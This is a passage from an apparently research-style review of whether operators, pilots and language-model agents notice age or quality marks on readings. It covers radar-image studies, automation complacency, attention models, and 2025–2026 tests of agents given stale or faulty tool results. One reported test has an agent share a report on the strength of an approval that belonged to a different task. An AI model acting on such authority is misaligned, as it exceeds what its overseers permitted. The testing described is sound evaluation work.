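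Software that compares readings, as in analytical redundancy, faces the same limit as the operator. If the tank has only a level gauge and an outlet meter, the software can find no more contradiction between the readings than she can, and it will mark the drifting level as good. A mark can do better when it carries information the readings lack, such as a technician's note that the transmitter is on a bench, a device's report of its own failure, or the measurement time. Without such information or a second sensor, the drifting gauge will look sound to the operator, the software and any agent that receives its value through a tool.

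## Experiments with readings that carried an age or quality mark

To find out whether people use a mark, researchers have to show them a marked value and record what they do. Telling participants to read the mark tests only whether they understand it. Researchers can learn whether participants keep checking the mark, and whether it changes their decisions, by also having them fly an aircraft.

Many of these experiments gave pilots weather radar images. The images always reach the cockpit late and normally carry a time or an age, so researchers can study marked data that pilots ordinarily use. The results apply more directly to ages and times than to status letters such as "CST".

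### Three ways of showing an age

Hua (2014), in *Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment*, a dissertation at the University of Oklahoma, compared three ways to show the age of a radar image. For example, at 14:10 a display can describe an image from 14:02 as eight minutes old, print both times and leave the subtraction to the reader, or draw the gap on a clock face. The 21 participants were students with an average age of 22.6. They saw two radar images side by side, both with the same kind of time mark, and clicked on the more recent one.

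The direct age format showed the age as short text, such as "-3mins". The clock face had one minute hand for the time of the observation and another for the present, with the wedge between them in red. The last format showed both times as digits in UTC, the standard time that aviation uses worldwide. The ages ran from 1 to 29 minutes. Each participant answered 15 questions for every combination of format and age band, 135 in all.

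| Format | Correct, 1–9 minutes | Correct, 10–19 minutes | Correct, 20–29 minutes | Correct overall | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct age | 96.1% | 93.7% | about 90.5% | 93.4% | 2.03 seconds |
| Clock face | 84.1% | 80.6% | 59.1% | 74.6% | 2.64 seconds |
| UTC times | 79.4% | 68.6% | 74.9% | 74.3% | 3.38 seconds |

The figure of 90.5% follows from the averages. The dissertation prints 9.48 in its place, evidently a misprint.

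With only two possible answers, someone who guessed would be right half the time, so the percentages flatter the weaker formats. If we assume that participants either knew the answer or guessed, then:

share who knew = 2 × share correct − 1

This gives 87% for the direct age, 49% for each of the others, and only 18% for the clock face with images at least 20 minutes old.

The formats require different amounts of work from the reader. With direct ages, participants only had to decide which of two numbers was smaller. With UTC times they had to subtract twice, which is easy to get wrong when the times fall on either side of the hour, such as 13:58 and 14:07. The clock face needed no arithmetic, but two large wedges look alike.

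That last weakness matters less in a cockpit than in the experiment. A pilot rarely needs to know whether an image is 21 or 24 minutes old, since either is too old for steering round a nearby storm. Hua cites a 1972 study in which van Nes concluded that digits suit small, precise time differences, while a dial may be easier when a rough figure is enough. The experiment asked people which of two images was newer, a task that rewards precision, so the results may understate how useful the clock face is to a pilot who only wants to know whether an image is fresh or old.

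A direct age has to keep updating, so if the screen freezes at "8 min", the age becomes wrong, while a timestamp of "14:02" stays correct. The age is also wrong if the software counts from the wrong moment. The ages shown in the Brownsville and Bryan accidents were misleading, and a clearer format would not have corrected them.

The participants had no other tasks and knew that the experiment was testing the time mark. The experiment therefore shows that people understand a directly stated age better, but it can't show whether a busy pilot would look at one.

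### The same kind of mark on a busy flight

*Use of a Data-Linked Weather Information Display and Effects on Pilot Navigation* (Yuchnovicz, Novacek and colleagues, 2001) reports a flight simulator experiment for NASA with 25 pilots, all qualified to fly by instruments alone. Thirteen had a display with radar images and airport weather reports, and twelve relied on the radio and on what they had read before take-off. All the pilots had to deliver insulin to a patient at Wallops Island in Virginia, stopping at Richmond to collect another medicine, and could see nothing outside until just before landing.

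Each radar image was seven minutes old when it appeared and 14 minutes old when the next one replaced it. The display showed the time of the image, and instructors told the pilots twice to compare it with the cockpit clock. A thunderstorm initially approached Richmond at about 40 knots, so it could travel 4.7 nautical miles in seven minutes and 9.3 in 14. The researchers counted a decision at Richmond as good if the pilot turned away in time to stay at least 5 nautical miles from the hazardous weather. The storm's movement since the image was taken could use up nearly all of that margin or exceed it.

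The pilots knew about the delay at the start of the flight, but many said afterwards that they had soon begun to treat the images as live. Two said that 7 to 14 minutes was real time to them, compared with a pre-flight chart that could be hours old. On a scale where 5 meant agreement, the pilots with the display averaged 4.38 for a statement that it showed the current weather and 2.42 for a statement that they had checked the time stamp very regularly.

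These pilots had understood the mark, but most had stopped using it. Some ignored the delay and others assumed a fixed one, usually misjudging how far the weather had moved. The researchers found that working out the age at every glance would have been too much work, and several pilots asked for an indicator that showed the age directly. The simulator had no eye tracker, so the evidence on how often pilots looked at the time stamp comes from what they said.

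Answers to one question in a post-flight questionnaire suggest that the delay affected where pilots thought the storm was when they arrived at Richmond airport. The storm passed within a mile or two of the airport, and all twelve pilots without the display said it was at or near the airport. Three of those with the display placed it about 5 or 10 miles to the north-west, roughly where an image 7 to 14 minutes old would have shown it. Three pilots are too few to establish the cause, and several others with the display also had trouble judging distances on it.

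Six of the 13 pilots with the display made a good decision at Richmond, compared with six of the 12 without it. The difference was much larger on the way to Wallops. Eleven of the 12 pilots without the display flew safely around a line of storms, but only five of the 12 pilots with it who continued to Wallops did. The others generally tried to pass through or near a gap between two storms. The researchers had retouched this gap to make it look inviting.

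The age of the images does not explain the result on the way to Wallops, because those storms barely moved. The pilots without images mostly let the air traffic controller guide them around the storms, while the images seem to have encouraged the others to find their own way. The study also had no group that used the display without a time stamp, so it could not measure the stamp's effect.

In December 2001, Novacek, Burgess and colleagues reported the same team's second simulator study in *The Effect of Ownship Information and NexRad Resolution on Pilot Decision Making*. According to Hua's review, delayed images again led to noticeable errors in judging how close the severe weather was, and some participants again took 14-minute-old images to be live.

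Pilots in a real aircraft gave similar accounts. *Tactical vs. Strategic Behavior* (Latorella and Chamberlain, 2002) describes test flights on which a NASA pilot flew 12 private and other non-airline pilots towards storms in teams of three. On each flight, all three participants had radio reports, one also had a weather display, and another also had a window. Participants changed places between flights. Their training covered how often the display updated, but nobody told them that the images were suitable only for planning.

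Afterwards, pilots said they had used the display to "thread" through storm cells as well as to choose a route. Two of them thought of threading as reacting to weather 5 to 10 minutes away, although images updated every five minutes can be at least that old. According to Hua, half of the participants in Latorella and Chamberlain's work did not use the age of the images in their decisions, though on average participants agreed that the age was fairly apparent.

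### From the age to the storm's present position

A pilot who reads the age correctly still has to work out where the storm is now. Hua tested how well people do this in a second experiment with 31 pilots and student pilots, ten of whom had more than 1,000 flight hours. Each image showed its age directly, as 5, 10 or 20 minutes, and an X marked a point on the storm at the time of the observation. Participants clicked where that point would be now, then estimated its distance from their aircraft now and 15 minutes later. Some images showed the storm's movement with an arrow and a speed, while others were short animations of its previous positions.

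The pilots judged the storm's direction to within about three degrees but were poor at judging how far it had moved. We can compare their errors with those of a pilot who assumes the storm is still at the X, whose error is the distance the storm has travelled.

| Age of the image | Average distance the storm had moved | Average error of the pilots' clicks | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 7.1 nautical miles | 6.8 nautical miles | 5% |
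| 10 minutes | 10.6 nautical miles | 7.0 nautical miles | 33% |
| 20 minutes | 17.8 nautical miles | 11.2 nautical miles | 37% |

On these figures, correcting for the age helped with old images and made almost no difference with fairly fresh ones. Even the small gain at five minutes is doubtful. Hua planned for storms to move only 2 to 5 miles in that time. If they did, leaving the storm at the X would have been more accurate. The measured distances do not fit the planned speeds in other conditions either. The fastest storms moved 19 miles on average, which would take about 98 knots, far above the planned range. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

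As part of that pattern, pilots allowed too little for differences in speed. On average they moved slow storms about 10 miles when the correct distance was under 6, and fast storms about 14 miles when it was 19. Moving a fast storm too little is more dangerous when the storm is approaching, because the pilot believes it is further away than it is.

*Effects of Delayed Radar Information on Distance Estimation*, a conference paper on the experiment, reports that the pilots routinely underestimated the storm's present distance from the aircraft, which is the safer error. Their estimates were more accurate with 20-minute-old images than with fresher ones. Since their clicks were less accurate with the oldest images, the better estimates probably came from errors that happened to cancel out. When they estimated the distance 15 minutes ahead, they overestimated it for fast storms on old images.

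The pilots were about 80% confident in their estimates of the storm's present distance, whatever the age of the image and the speed of the storm. By the bound from the first section, a storm moving at 50 knots could be up to 4 miles from its displayed position after five minutes and 17 miles after 20. A pilot who took the age into account would normally be less sure of an estimate from the older image. However, every image was marked with its age, so the experiment can't show whether pilots would have been more confident, or less accurate, without that mark.

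Pilots were about equally accurate overall with animations and arrows, but 29 of the 31 preferred the animations, which also showed the storm growing and changing shape. Their preference is therefore a poor guide to which format helps them most.

### Letting software make the correction

If pilots struggle to work out where a storm has moved since the radar data was collected, software could do it for them. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research developed NEXRAD Valid Now, which uses past radar data to estimate where a storm is now, so its image is derived rather than directly observed. In selected cases, the estimated storm edge was within about 1.5 miles of the actual one.

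*An Assessment of Time-Based Active Reminders on Weather Related Behavior* (Ahlstrom and Racine, 2020), a report for the FAA, tested whether pilots understood the method. Fifty private pilots read a short briefing, which explained that the method was meant to remove the delay and that errors of about 1.5 miles would remain. They also saw example images, then answered a questionnaire.

When asked how much delay there was in the images, only 31 of the 50 gave the intended answer, "no delay". Fifteen chose a small delay and four a variable one. On the amount of error, 28 gave the intended answer. Thirty-six recognised that delay and error meant different things, but only 21 correctly identified which of a list of statements described the old and new images.

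The corrected image estimates the present from old data, so the pilots who answered "small delay" had a reasonable case. Software can move a storm that the radar has already seen, but it can't show one that formed after the last scan, such as the developing shower in the Bryan accident. A single number for the image's age can't express both the time it represents and the age of its data, and many pilots were still unsure of the difference after a briefing of a few minutes.

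Most of the pilots thought they could tolerate an error of 1.5 miles. They were more worried that other pilots would use the better image to fly closer to storms or through gaps. A 2004 study by Beringer and Ball, which Hua reviews, provides some evidence for that concern. Pilots with sharper radar images tended to fly closer to storm cells than pilots with coarser ones. A coarse image may act as an accidental quality mark because its large blocks make it obvious that the edges are approximate.

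The same 50 pilots also tested a reminder timer while flying towards a stalled thunderstorm in a simulator. The timer calculated when they would come within 20 miles of the storm, the minimum distance the FAA recommends for severe storms, and counted down to that moment. The countdown began 10 miles before that point for some pilots and 20 miles before it for the others.

Starting the countdown earlier made no important difference to how far pilots stayed from hazardous weather. Ahlstrom and Racine estimated that the pilots' average distance was between about 10 and 17 miles, much closer than recommended. Every group had a countdown, so the experiment could not test whether pilots would have flown even closer without one.

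An earlier study from the same programme did include a comparison group. Some pilots had a weather display that showed a line when they came within 20 miles of dangerous weather, while the others had no weather display. Ahlstrom and Racine report that pilots with the line entered areas with a visibility of one mile eight times, compared with 15 times for the others, but that the average closest approach to a storm was similar in the two groups, at 4.9 nautical miles with the line and 5.3 without it.

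The pilots in that study agreed with the 20-mile rule and said they meant to follow it, so the researchers attributed the failure to difficulty in judging distance. Alternatively, pilots who had a destination to reach may have given the rule less weight in the air than on a questionnaire. The results do not rule out either explanation.

### Marks that change while nobody is looking

A mark is useful only if it changes when the value does and someone notices the change. The display that Yuchnovicz and colleagues tested showed airport weather as symbols based on official reports. During the flight, the symbol for Richmond changed from conditions in which pilots can fly by sight to conditions that require instruments. Only one of the 13 pilots with the display noticed, and he had already decided not to land there.

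*Change blindness* is psychologists' term for failing to notice a change in something in plain view. Ahlstrom and Suss used it in the title of a 2014 FAA report on how pilots perceive weather symbols. The Richmond case can't establish how often change blindness happens, because some pilots may not have had that part of the map on the screen when the symbol changed.

The display also offered the airport reports as text. The researchers counted text use for 12 pilots, eight of whom opened it at least once before deciding about Richmond. Many pilots had trouble with the abbreviated codes, though airline pilots had less than the others. A pilot might miss a change in the symbol, even though it could be read at a glance, or open the text and misread it. Many pilots asked for plain English, which would remove the need to decode the text, but they would still have to open it.

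Some pilots suggested an age indicator that changed size or shape as the image got older. Pilots would not have to calculate the age themselves, but a mark that grows slowly is easy to overlook, and Hua's participants found large wedges hard to tell apart. Hua also describes a commercial system that changed the colour of each weather product's button to show how current the product was. To interpret the colours, pilots had to learn how often the provider sent each product, since ten minutes is old for a radar image but recent for an hourly airport report.

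A changing mark did help in an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a computer aid that advised them when ice formed on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also saw its updated confidence in its current advice.

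Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. An overall accuracy figure is not much help with that decision, because if an aid is right 70% of the time, a pilot still does not know whether its current advice is right.

The pilots in this experiment also had less to work out than those with the radar images, because the mark applied directly to the advice and they did not need to turn an age into a storm's position and then choose a route. If they followed the advice and the aircraft responded badly, they had a second reason to change what they were doing. Either difference could explain why the mark affected what they did, and the experiment did not separate the two. Both groups in this experiment had some information about reliability, one from a changing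 mark and the other from a fixed one, so the results don't show how pilots with no mark would have performed.

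## Why people miss such marks, and which causes a language model could share

Most of the pilots in NASA's simulator understood the time stamp on their radar images but soon stopped checking it. Psychologists explain lapses like this in several ways, some based on where people look and others on how people come to rely on equipment that usually works. Explanations that depend on where the eyes point cannot apply to a language model, which receives text, but those that depend on a long run of good readings might.

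### Where people look

SEEV is a model of visual attention that predicts how often a person will look at each part of a workspace. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value, which Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, apply to cockpits. Salience is how strongly something stands out from its background. Effort is the cost of moving the eyes to it, which grows with distance. Expectancy is how often the viewer expects something to happen there. Value is the priority of the task that the place serves, multiplied by the place's relevance to that task. The model gives each term a weight and adds them up:

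pull of a place = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Suppose an operator is filling one tank while a small grey "S" is shown beside the level of another, on a screen to her left. The letter is faint, she has to turn her head to see it, it has not changed for months, and she is not working on that tank. All four factors make her less likely to look at it, and making the letter red would change only its salience. *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces*, by Steelman, McCarley and Wickens, makes the same point about warnings in general. Design standards stress salience, but the viewer's task and the rest of the display also affect whether she notices an alert.

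An extended version, N-SEEV, predicts whether someone will notice a new event. A simulated eye moves to a new spot twice a second, and the event counts as missed if the eye has not reached it within 7.5 seconds, which allows 15 looks. If every look had the same chance of landing on the event, then:

chance of missing it = (1 − chance per look)¹⁵

People would miss 46% of events in a place that gets 5% of their looks, and 21% in a place that gets 10%. The real model is more detailed because the odds of looking at a place depend on where the eye already is. But the calculation shows how people can miss a mark in a corner they rarely look at, even when nothing covers it.

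Wickens and colleagues compared the model with results from 25 studies in realistic cockpit simulators, where pilots missed an average of 32% of events such as warning lights, weather alerts and aircraft on the runway. Outside the window, they missed 50% of the events that took them completely by surprise and 23% of those that came after an earlier failure. On the instruments, they missed 41% in both cases. The researchers had not expected this and suspected that the studies differed in other ways. If the result is real, pilots who have met one failure are no better at spotting the next one on the instrument panel, where data-quality marks usually appear.

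A compelling display can make people more likely to miss events elsewhere. Pilots with a "highway in the sky", a three-dimensional picture of the path to follow, missed 55% of the most surprising events outside, compared with 33% for pilots without it. The map on the Royal Majesty's bridge may have held her officers' attention in a similar way.

N-SEEV's predictions correlated at 0.73 with the observed miss rates across six conditions. This is fairly weak support, because six unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation that strong, in either direction, about one time in ten. The researchers' only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it fitted the data best. The model does better at predicting where pilots look. In a Boeing 747 simulator, SEEV accounted for 75% of the variation in how long pilots looked at each area.

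Looking in the wrong place does not fully explain why people miss a mark that stays on the screen. The Royal Majesty's officers may have read their hourly positions from the same small screen that showed the letters "DR". Change blindness may partly explain this. Wickens and colleagues conclude that people are poor at noticing changes that are unexpected, faint and away from the centre of gaze. The flicker of a change usually attracts the eye. Someone who was looking elsewhere at that moment later sees an ordinary-looking screen and has to remember that the letters were not there before.

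Their paper also cites a 1996 study by Jones and Endsley, who found that most breakdowns in pilots' awareness of their situation began with a failure to notice something. In the nuclear simulator experiments described in the first section, most errors came later, when crews had to work out what was wrong. The two fields may differ, since a nuclear crew has loud alarms and a complicated plant to diagnose.

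### Relying on equipment that usually works

*Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of an automated system that a person has come to regard as reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it.

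*Automation bias* is the habit of using a machine's output in place of one's own checks. It leads to errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it and that it can affect teams as well as individuals. Adding a second officer who relies on the same map is therefore less protection than it seems.

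In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish complacency from automation bias by how the machine first fails after a run of correct results. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, and missing advice exposes complacency. The Ohio control room's failed alarm software was a case of missing advice. An unmarked stale value can be both, because the number is wrong and the warning that should accompany it is missing.

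Complacency is a disputed explanation for missed marks. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued in 2003 that an operator is complacent only if she checks less often than she should, so researchers first need to work out how often she should check. If a gauge fails once in ten years, checking it once a shift may be a sensible use of her time. She can still miss a fault that develops within minutes, and investigators will then find that she was not looking, even though she may have checked as often as she should.

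### The arithmetic of false marks

People can also rely on equipment too little. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and false alarms are a common cause of neglect. A mark can be false surprisingly often even when the software that sets it is good. Suppose 1% of readings are bad, and the software marks 95% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 5% of the good ones. Out of 10,000 readings:

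| | Bad readings | Good readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not marked | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 marks are true, or about 16%. In general:

share of marks that are true = (b × c) ÷ (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of readings that are bad, c is the share of bad readings that the software catches, and f is the share of good readings that it marks by mistake. Good readings are so much more common that a small error rate among them produces most of the marks. Catching every bad reading would raise the share of true marks only to 17%. To make half the marks true, the designer would have to cut the false-mark rate from 5% to about 1%.

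A mark that is wrong five times out of six is still useful. A marked reading has a 16% chance of being bad, compared with 1% for readings overall and about 0.05% for unmarked ones. Checking every marked reading is worthwhile if acting on a bad one would be more than about six times as bad as having to make a check.

People often don't respond this way. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. An operator who did the same here would check 16% of the marks without knowing which were true. She would find about 15 of the 100 bad readings, although the software had marked 95.

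The effect of false alarms is less certain outside the laboratory. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 warnings of aircraft on conflicting paths and judged almost half of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings did not respond less often, or more slowly, to true ones. They often acted before the warning sounded, so they were not depending on it. An operator with only one gauge and a status letter has no other way to see the problem.

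### Which causes could apply to a language model

Much of SEEV does not apply to an agent that receives text. If a tool result reads "level: 62, status: uncertain", the status enters the model's input together with the number, so the model does not have to look elsewhere on a screen to find it.

A mark can be in the input and still have little influence on the output. Most language models use a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). At each step the model computes a score for every piece of text it can draw on and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

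weight of a piece = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all pieces

A language model's attention scores each piece of the input and uses softmax to convert the scores into weights that add up to 100%. A mark that scores three points higher than every other piece gets 17% of the weight among 100 others, but only 0.2% among 10,000. If it scores 12 points higher, it gets 94% even among 10,000. A long input therefore leaves a mark with little weight only if the model has learned to score such marks too low. A real model runs many of these calculations in parallel, so the example shows only that a mark could get little weight.

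Some evidence suggests that models give such marks little weight. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether 18 models would call a tool again once its earlier result had become too old. Models that write out their reasoning before answering rarely mentioned the timestamps in their input. Yet earlier studies had found that models can reason well about dates when asked to. The pilots in NASA's simulator showed a similar gap between understanding a timestamp and using it.

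Models may also have something like automation bias. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* found that agents respond to explicit errors much more reliably than to plausible wrong values. It also cites experiments by Sun and colleagues, in which models often accepted the output of a deliberately faulty calculator. A short warning in the prompt improved detection in those experiments, but in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* a line asking the agent to check each result did not. The tasks may explain the difference, because Sun and colleagues asked models to accept or reject a single output, while the other agents had a longer job to finish. If so, such instructions work on models mainly when checking is the task, which is close to what Parasuraman and Manzey concluded about people.

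An operator learns to trust a gauge from years of correct readings, but it is less clear where a language model's trust comes from. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a simulated network of simple connected units that reproduces the basic complacency effect, along with the effects of task complexity and of handing control back to the operator from time to time. The simulation shows that complacency does not require boredom or laziness, and a language model is also a network of connected units. But a language model's connections normally stay fixed while it works, so its trust in tools would have to come from training or from a run of correct results earlier in the same input.

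Models also lack the current time, which operators usually know. An agent that reads "62, measured at 14:02" in a tool result can't calculate the reading's age unless it finds the current time in its input or gets it from another tool. An operator whose clock has stopped can still estimate the time by looking out of the window or remembering when her shift began. Cheng and colleagues found that without timestamps, most models' decisions about calling a tool again matched people's preferences about as well as random guessing.

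It is harder to judge whether a long input makes a model miss a mark. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models answered questions less accurately when the relevant passage was in the middle of a long input than when it was at either end. Those models are now three years old, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested also made worse decisions in long conversations, but for a different reason. They called tools more often as the number of turns grew, including when people would have reused the earlier answer.

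False marks are the cause least likely to affect a language model in the same way they affect people. An agent starting a new task usually has no record of marks from earlier tasks, so it hasn't learned to discount them. During a long task, though, it might see dozens of marks and learn which were false, and it could then begin to discount marks much as people do.

### Five predictions

If agents fail as operators do, whatever the cause, five results should follow:

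1. An explicit mark helps but does not ensure detection. Agents should catch more faulty values with a mark than without one, and still let some marked values through. A test needs the same faulty value in both conditions, which the experiments on pilots mostly lacked.

2. A mark that needs arithmetic works worse than a stated age. "Measured 14:02, now 14:10" should do worse than "8 minutes old", as it did for Hua's participants. One result already counts against this. Cheng and colleagues found that stating the elapsed time, in place of leaving the model to subtract, barely improved most models' decisions.

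3. Agents discount frequent false marks. In a long task, an agent that has already met many false marks should be less likely to act on a true one.

4. Agents miss a mark that is far from the value or outside the task. The same words should have less effect in a header or footnote than beside the number, and less effect when the question is about something else.

5. Noticing a mark does not ensure a changed action. An agent may write that a reading is old and then use it anyway. To detect this, researchers have to record what the agent wrote and what it did separately.

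The fifth prediction is easy to test at the wrong stage. Cheng and colleagues found that models whose reasoning ended in a decision to call a tool almost always called it. But these models had already passed the stage where operators who carry on despite a mark more often go wrong, which is between noticing the mark and deciding that it matters.

### The case for the autopilot

A rival view is that an agent resembles the Royal Majesty's autopilot more than the ship's officers. The autopilot steered by data marked invalid because nobody had programmed it to check the status. Salience, workload and trust did not affect its behaviour, so anyone trying to predict it would have had to read its program, and research on human attention would not have helped.

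The pattern in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* fits this view, since agents mostly reacted to an explicit error message but often accepted a wrong value in the right format. The autopilot likewise accepted the dead-reckoned positions because they looked like ordinary data. In both cases, the form of a fault matters more to whether it is noticed than the size of the error.

The effects of training support the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues found that a one-line reminder that time was passing had almost no effect, while further training on examples of people's preferences produced large gains in five small models. For people, Parasuraman and Manzey found that training does not prevent automation bias. Training gives an operator information that she may or may not use in the middle of a delivery, whereas training a model changes the connections that produce its behaviour, which is closer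 to rewriting the autopilot's program. If that comparison holds, developers can learn little from the design of warning symbols and should ask what rules the model has acquired and what the software around it checks.

The two views predict different results when researchers change one thing at a time:

| What the researchers change | An agent that behaves like an operator | An agent that behaves like a receiving system |
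|---|---|---|
| They state the age instead of two times | Catches more stale values | Does equally well if it has a rule for both forms |
| They make many earlier marks false | Acts on fewer later marks | Acts as before |
| They move the mark away from the number | Misses it more often | Acts as before if its rule covers the new place, and otherwise always misses it |
| They run the same task again | Sometimes responds differently | Responds the same way |

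Agents clearly differ from an autopilot on repeated runs. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two runs of the same task by the same model, with no fault in either, ended in the same state only 63% of the time. This counts against the strict version of the rival view, but the variation need not reflect human-like judgement, since a program that chose among its options at random would also vary.

Some models also respond to rules that nobody has built into them. When Cheng and colleagues gave models detailed instructions with worked examples of when to check again, the decisions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini improved substantially, but those of most other models improved little. A defender of the rival view can reply that such instructions are themselves a program, written in English and placed in the input, so a developer who forgets to write them has made the same mistake as the autopilot's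 designers.

A mark that no rule covers, the case raised in the first section, would be a better test of the two views. Suppose a technician types "float looked sticky this morning" in the comment field of a tank reading, and neither the prompt nor the surrounding software mentions comments. An agent that on some runs asked for a dipstick reading would be acting more like an operator than like the autopilot.

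## Experiments with language-model agents given stale or faulty tool results

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 gave language models old or faulty information and recorded what the models did with it. None included anything like the technician's comment about a sticky float, but together they bear on most of the five predictions. Their results may become outdated sooner than those of the pilot studies, because human vision and memory have changed little since 2001, while developers replace language models every few months and a new model may treat the same tool result differently.

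### Faulty results with and without a warning

The first prediction is that an explicit mark helps detection but does not ensure it. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents worked through 24 tasks in simulated software such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading interface. In each faulty trial, one tool call timed out, requested a tool that no longer existed, used a parameter name that the tool no longer accepted, or returned a wrong value in the right format. A separate language model, which did not know whether there had been a fault, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

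When the tool returned an error message, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong value and no message, they did so in 58.8%. But they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which the call had worked properly, so some reports in the faulty trials were probably false alarms that happened to be right. If agents raise false alarms equally often with and without a fault, then:

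share that noticed = (share that reported a problem − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

This gives 88% for announced faults and 44% for silent ones. The rates barely varied with the kind of error message, ranging from 91.2% to 91.6% across all three, although a timeout needs only a second try and a missing tool needs a new plan.

The gap between announced and silent faults is too large for the study's weaknesses to explain. The study had only 24 tasks, but even the top of the 95% confidence interval for silent faults (46% to 71%) is far below the rate for announced ones. The judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of the 92 trials that both coded. If the judge's mistakes were random, they would have narrowed the gap, so the real gap may be wider.

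The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in two versions, one that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, have since released newer models.

The error message replaced the value, so the agent had no wrong number to use, whereas the silent fault supplied one. The experiment therefore doesn't cleanly test the effect of marking a value as unreliable. It is closer to a comparison of the Royal Majesty's two GPS receivers. The replacement receiver blanked its position when it lost the satellites, while the original kept sending plausible positions.

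In *TRAP*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026 and has since followed with GPT-5.6. They gave it the same tool result with and without three fields describing the result's age. The agent had to check that a report was approved for sharing and then share it. The approval it received was genuine but belonged to a different task, so acting on it was wrong whatever its age. For the oldest results, the three fields held a version number, a label for the period and the value "high_stale".

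With the oldest results, the agent acted wrongly in all ten trials without the fields and in six of ten with them. With fresh or intermediate-age results, it acted wrongly every time, with or without the fields. A field that describes a result as fresh gives the agent no reason to reject it.

With only ten trials per condition, a split at least as uneven as ten against six would occur by chance about 9% of the time if the fields had no effect. The fields were also more explicit than most real marks. An agent can see from "high_stale" that the result is too old, but a reader of "not topical" has to work out what the code means and whether it matters for the task.

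Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, tested agents on stale values and eleven other faults. Their software records what an agent's tools return in a normal run, then replays those results with one changed. To pass each of the ten stale-data scenarios, an agent had to recognise that the value might be out of date. The table shows how many of the ten scenarios each agent passed for each of five faults.

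| Agent | Timeout | Stale value | Two sources conflict | Answer to another question | Empty result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, calling tools directly | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, alternating reasoning and tool calls | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

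On average, the agents passed half of the stale-data scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro handled an empty result correctly nine times out of ten but did no better than most of the other agents with a stale value. Unlike an empty or irrelevant result, a stale one contains an answer to the question that used to be right.

In one scenario, a user asked for the most recent figure for India's population. Mazumder and Lia replaced the tool's 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The result had a field for the year. Both Gemini agents and Llama presented the old figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that it was not current and added a United Nations estimate for 2024, and GPT-4.1 mini gave the 2024 figure.

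Mazumder and Lia attribute the difference to the year field, which two agents read and three ignored. But a language model has probably seen figures for India's population many times in training, so the two successful agents may have recognised the number as old. An agent that reads a tank level of 62% has no remembered value to compare it with. The case may therefore overstate how well agents use a date when it is the only sign that a value is old.

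Mazumder and Lia tried several standard safeguards on Llama, the weakest agent, but its score on stale data stayed at three or four out of ten with each safeguard and with all of them together. Automatic retries raised its score on timeouts from three to ten, because the software detected the error and repeated the call. A call that returns a stale value reports success, so it never triggers a retry.

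Differences of one or two scenarios in these results mean little. An agent that passes five scenarios out of ten could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Llama ran the whole set twice without safeguards, and it passed one of the scenarios with irrelevant answers the first time and three the second. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios on stale and other silently faulty data themselves, so they ask readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis. Of the four models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro is recent. Google's Flash models had reached version 3.8 by September 2026.

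Mazumder and Lia's work also bears on whether agents behave like a receiving system, which responds in the same way every time. They set the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks its next word, to zero. When they repeated 36 scenarios, every pass or fail result stayed the same. The agents in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* ran at a temperature of 1, which probably explains part of the variation between their runs. Developers choose this setting, so variation alone is poor evidence that an agent exercises judgement as an operator does.

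The first prediction holds so far. Agents let many unmarked faulty values through. When the faulty values were marked, GPT-5.5 let fewer through but still acted on most of them. But the evidence that the mark itself made the difference comes from one model in one scenario.

### Dates, ages and arithmetic

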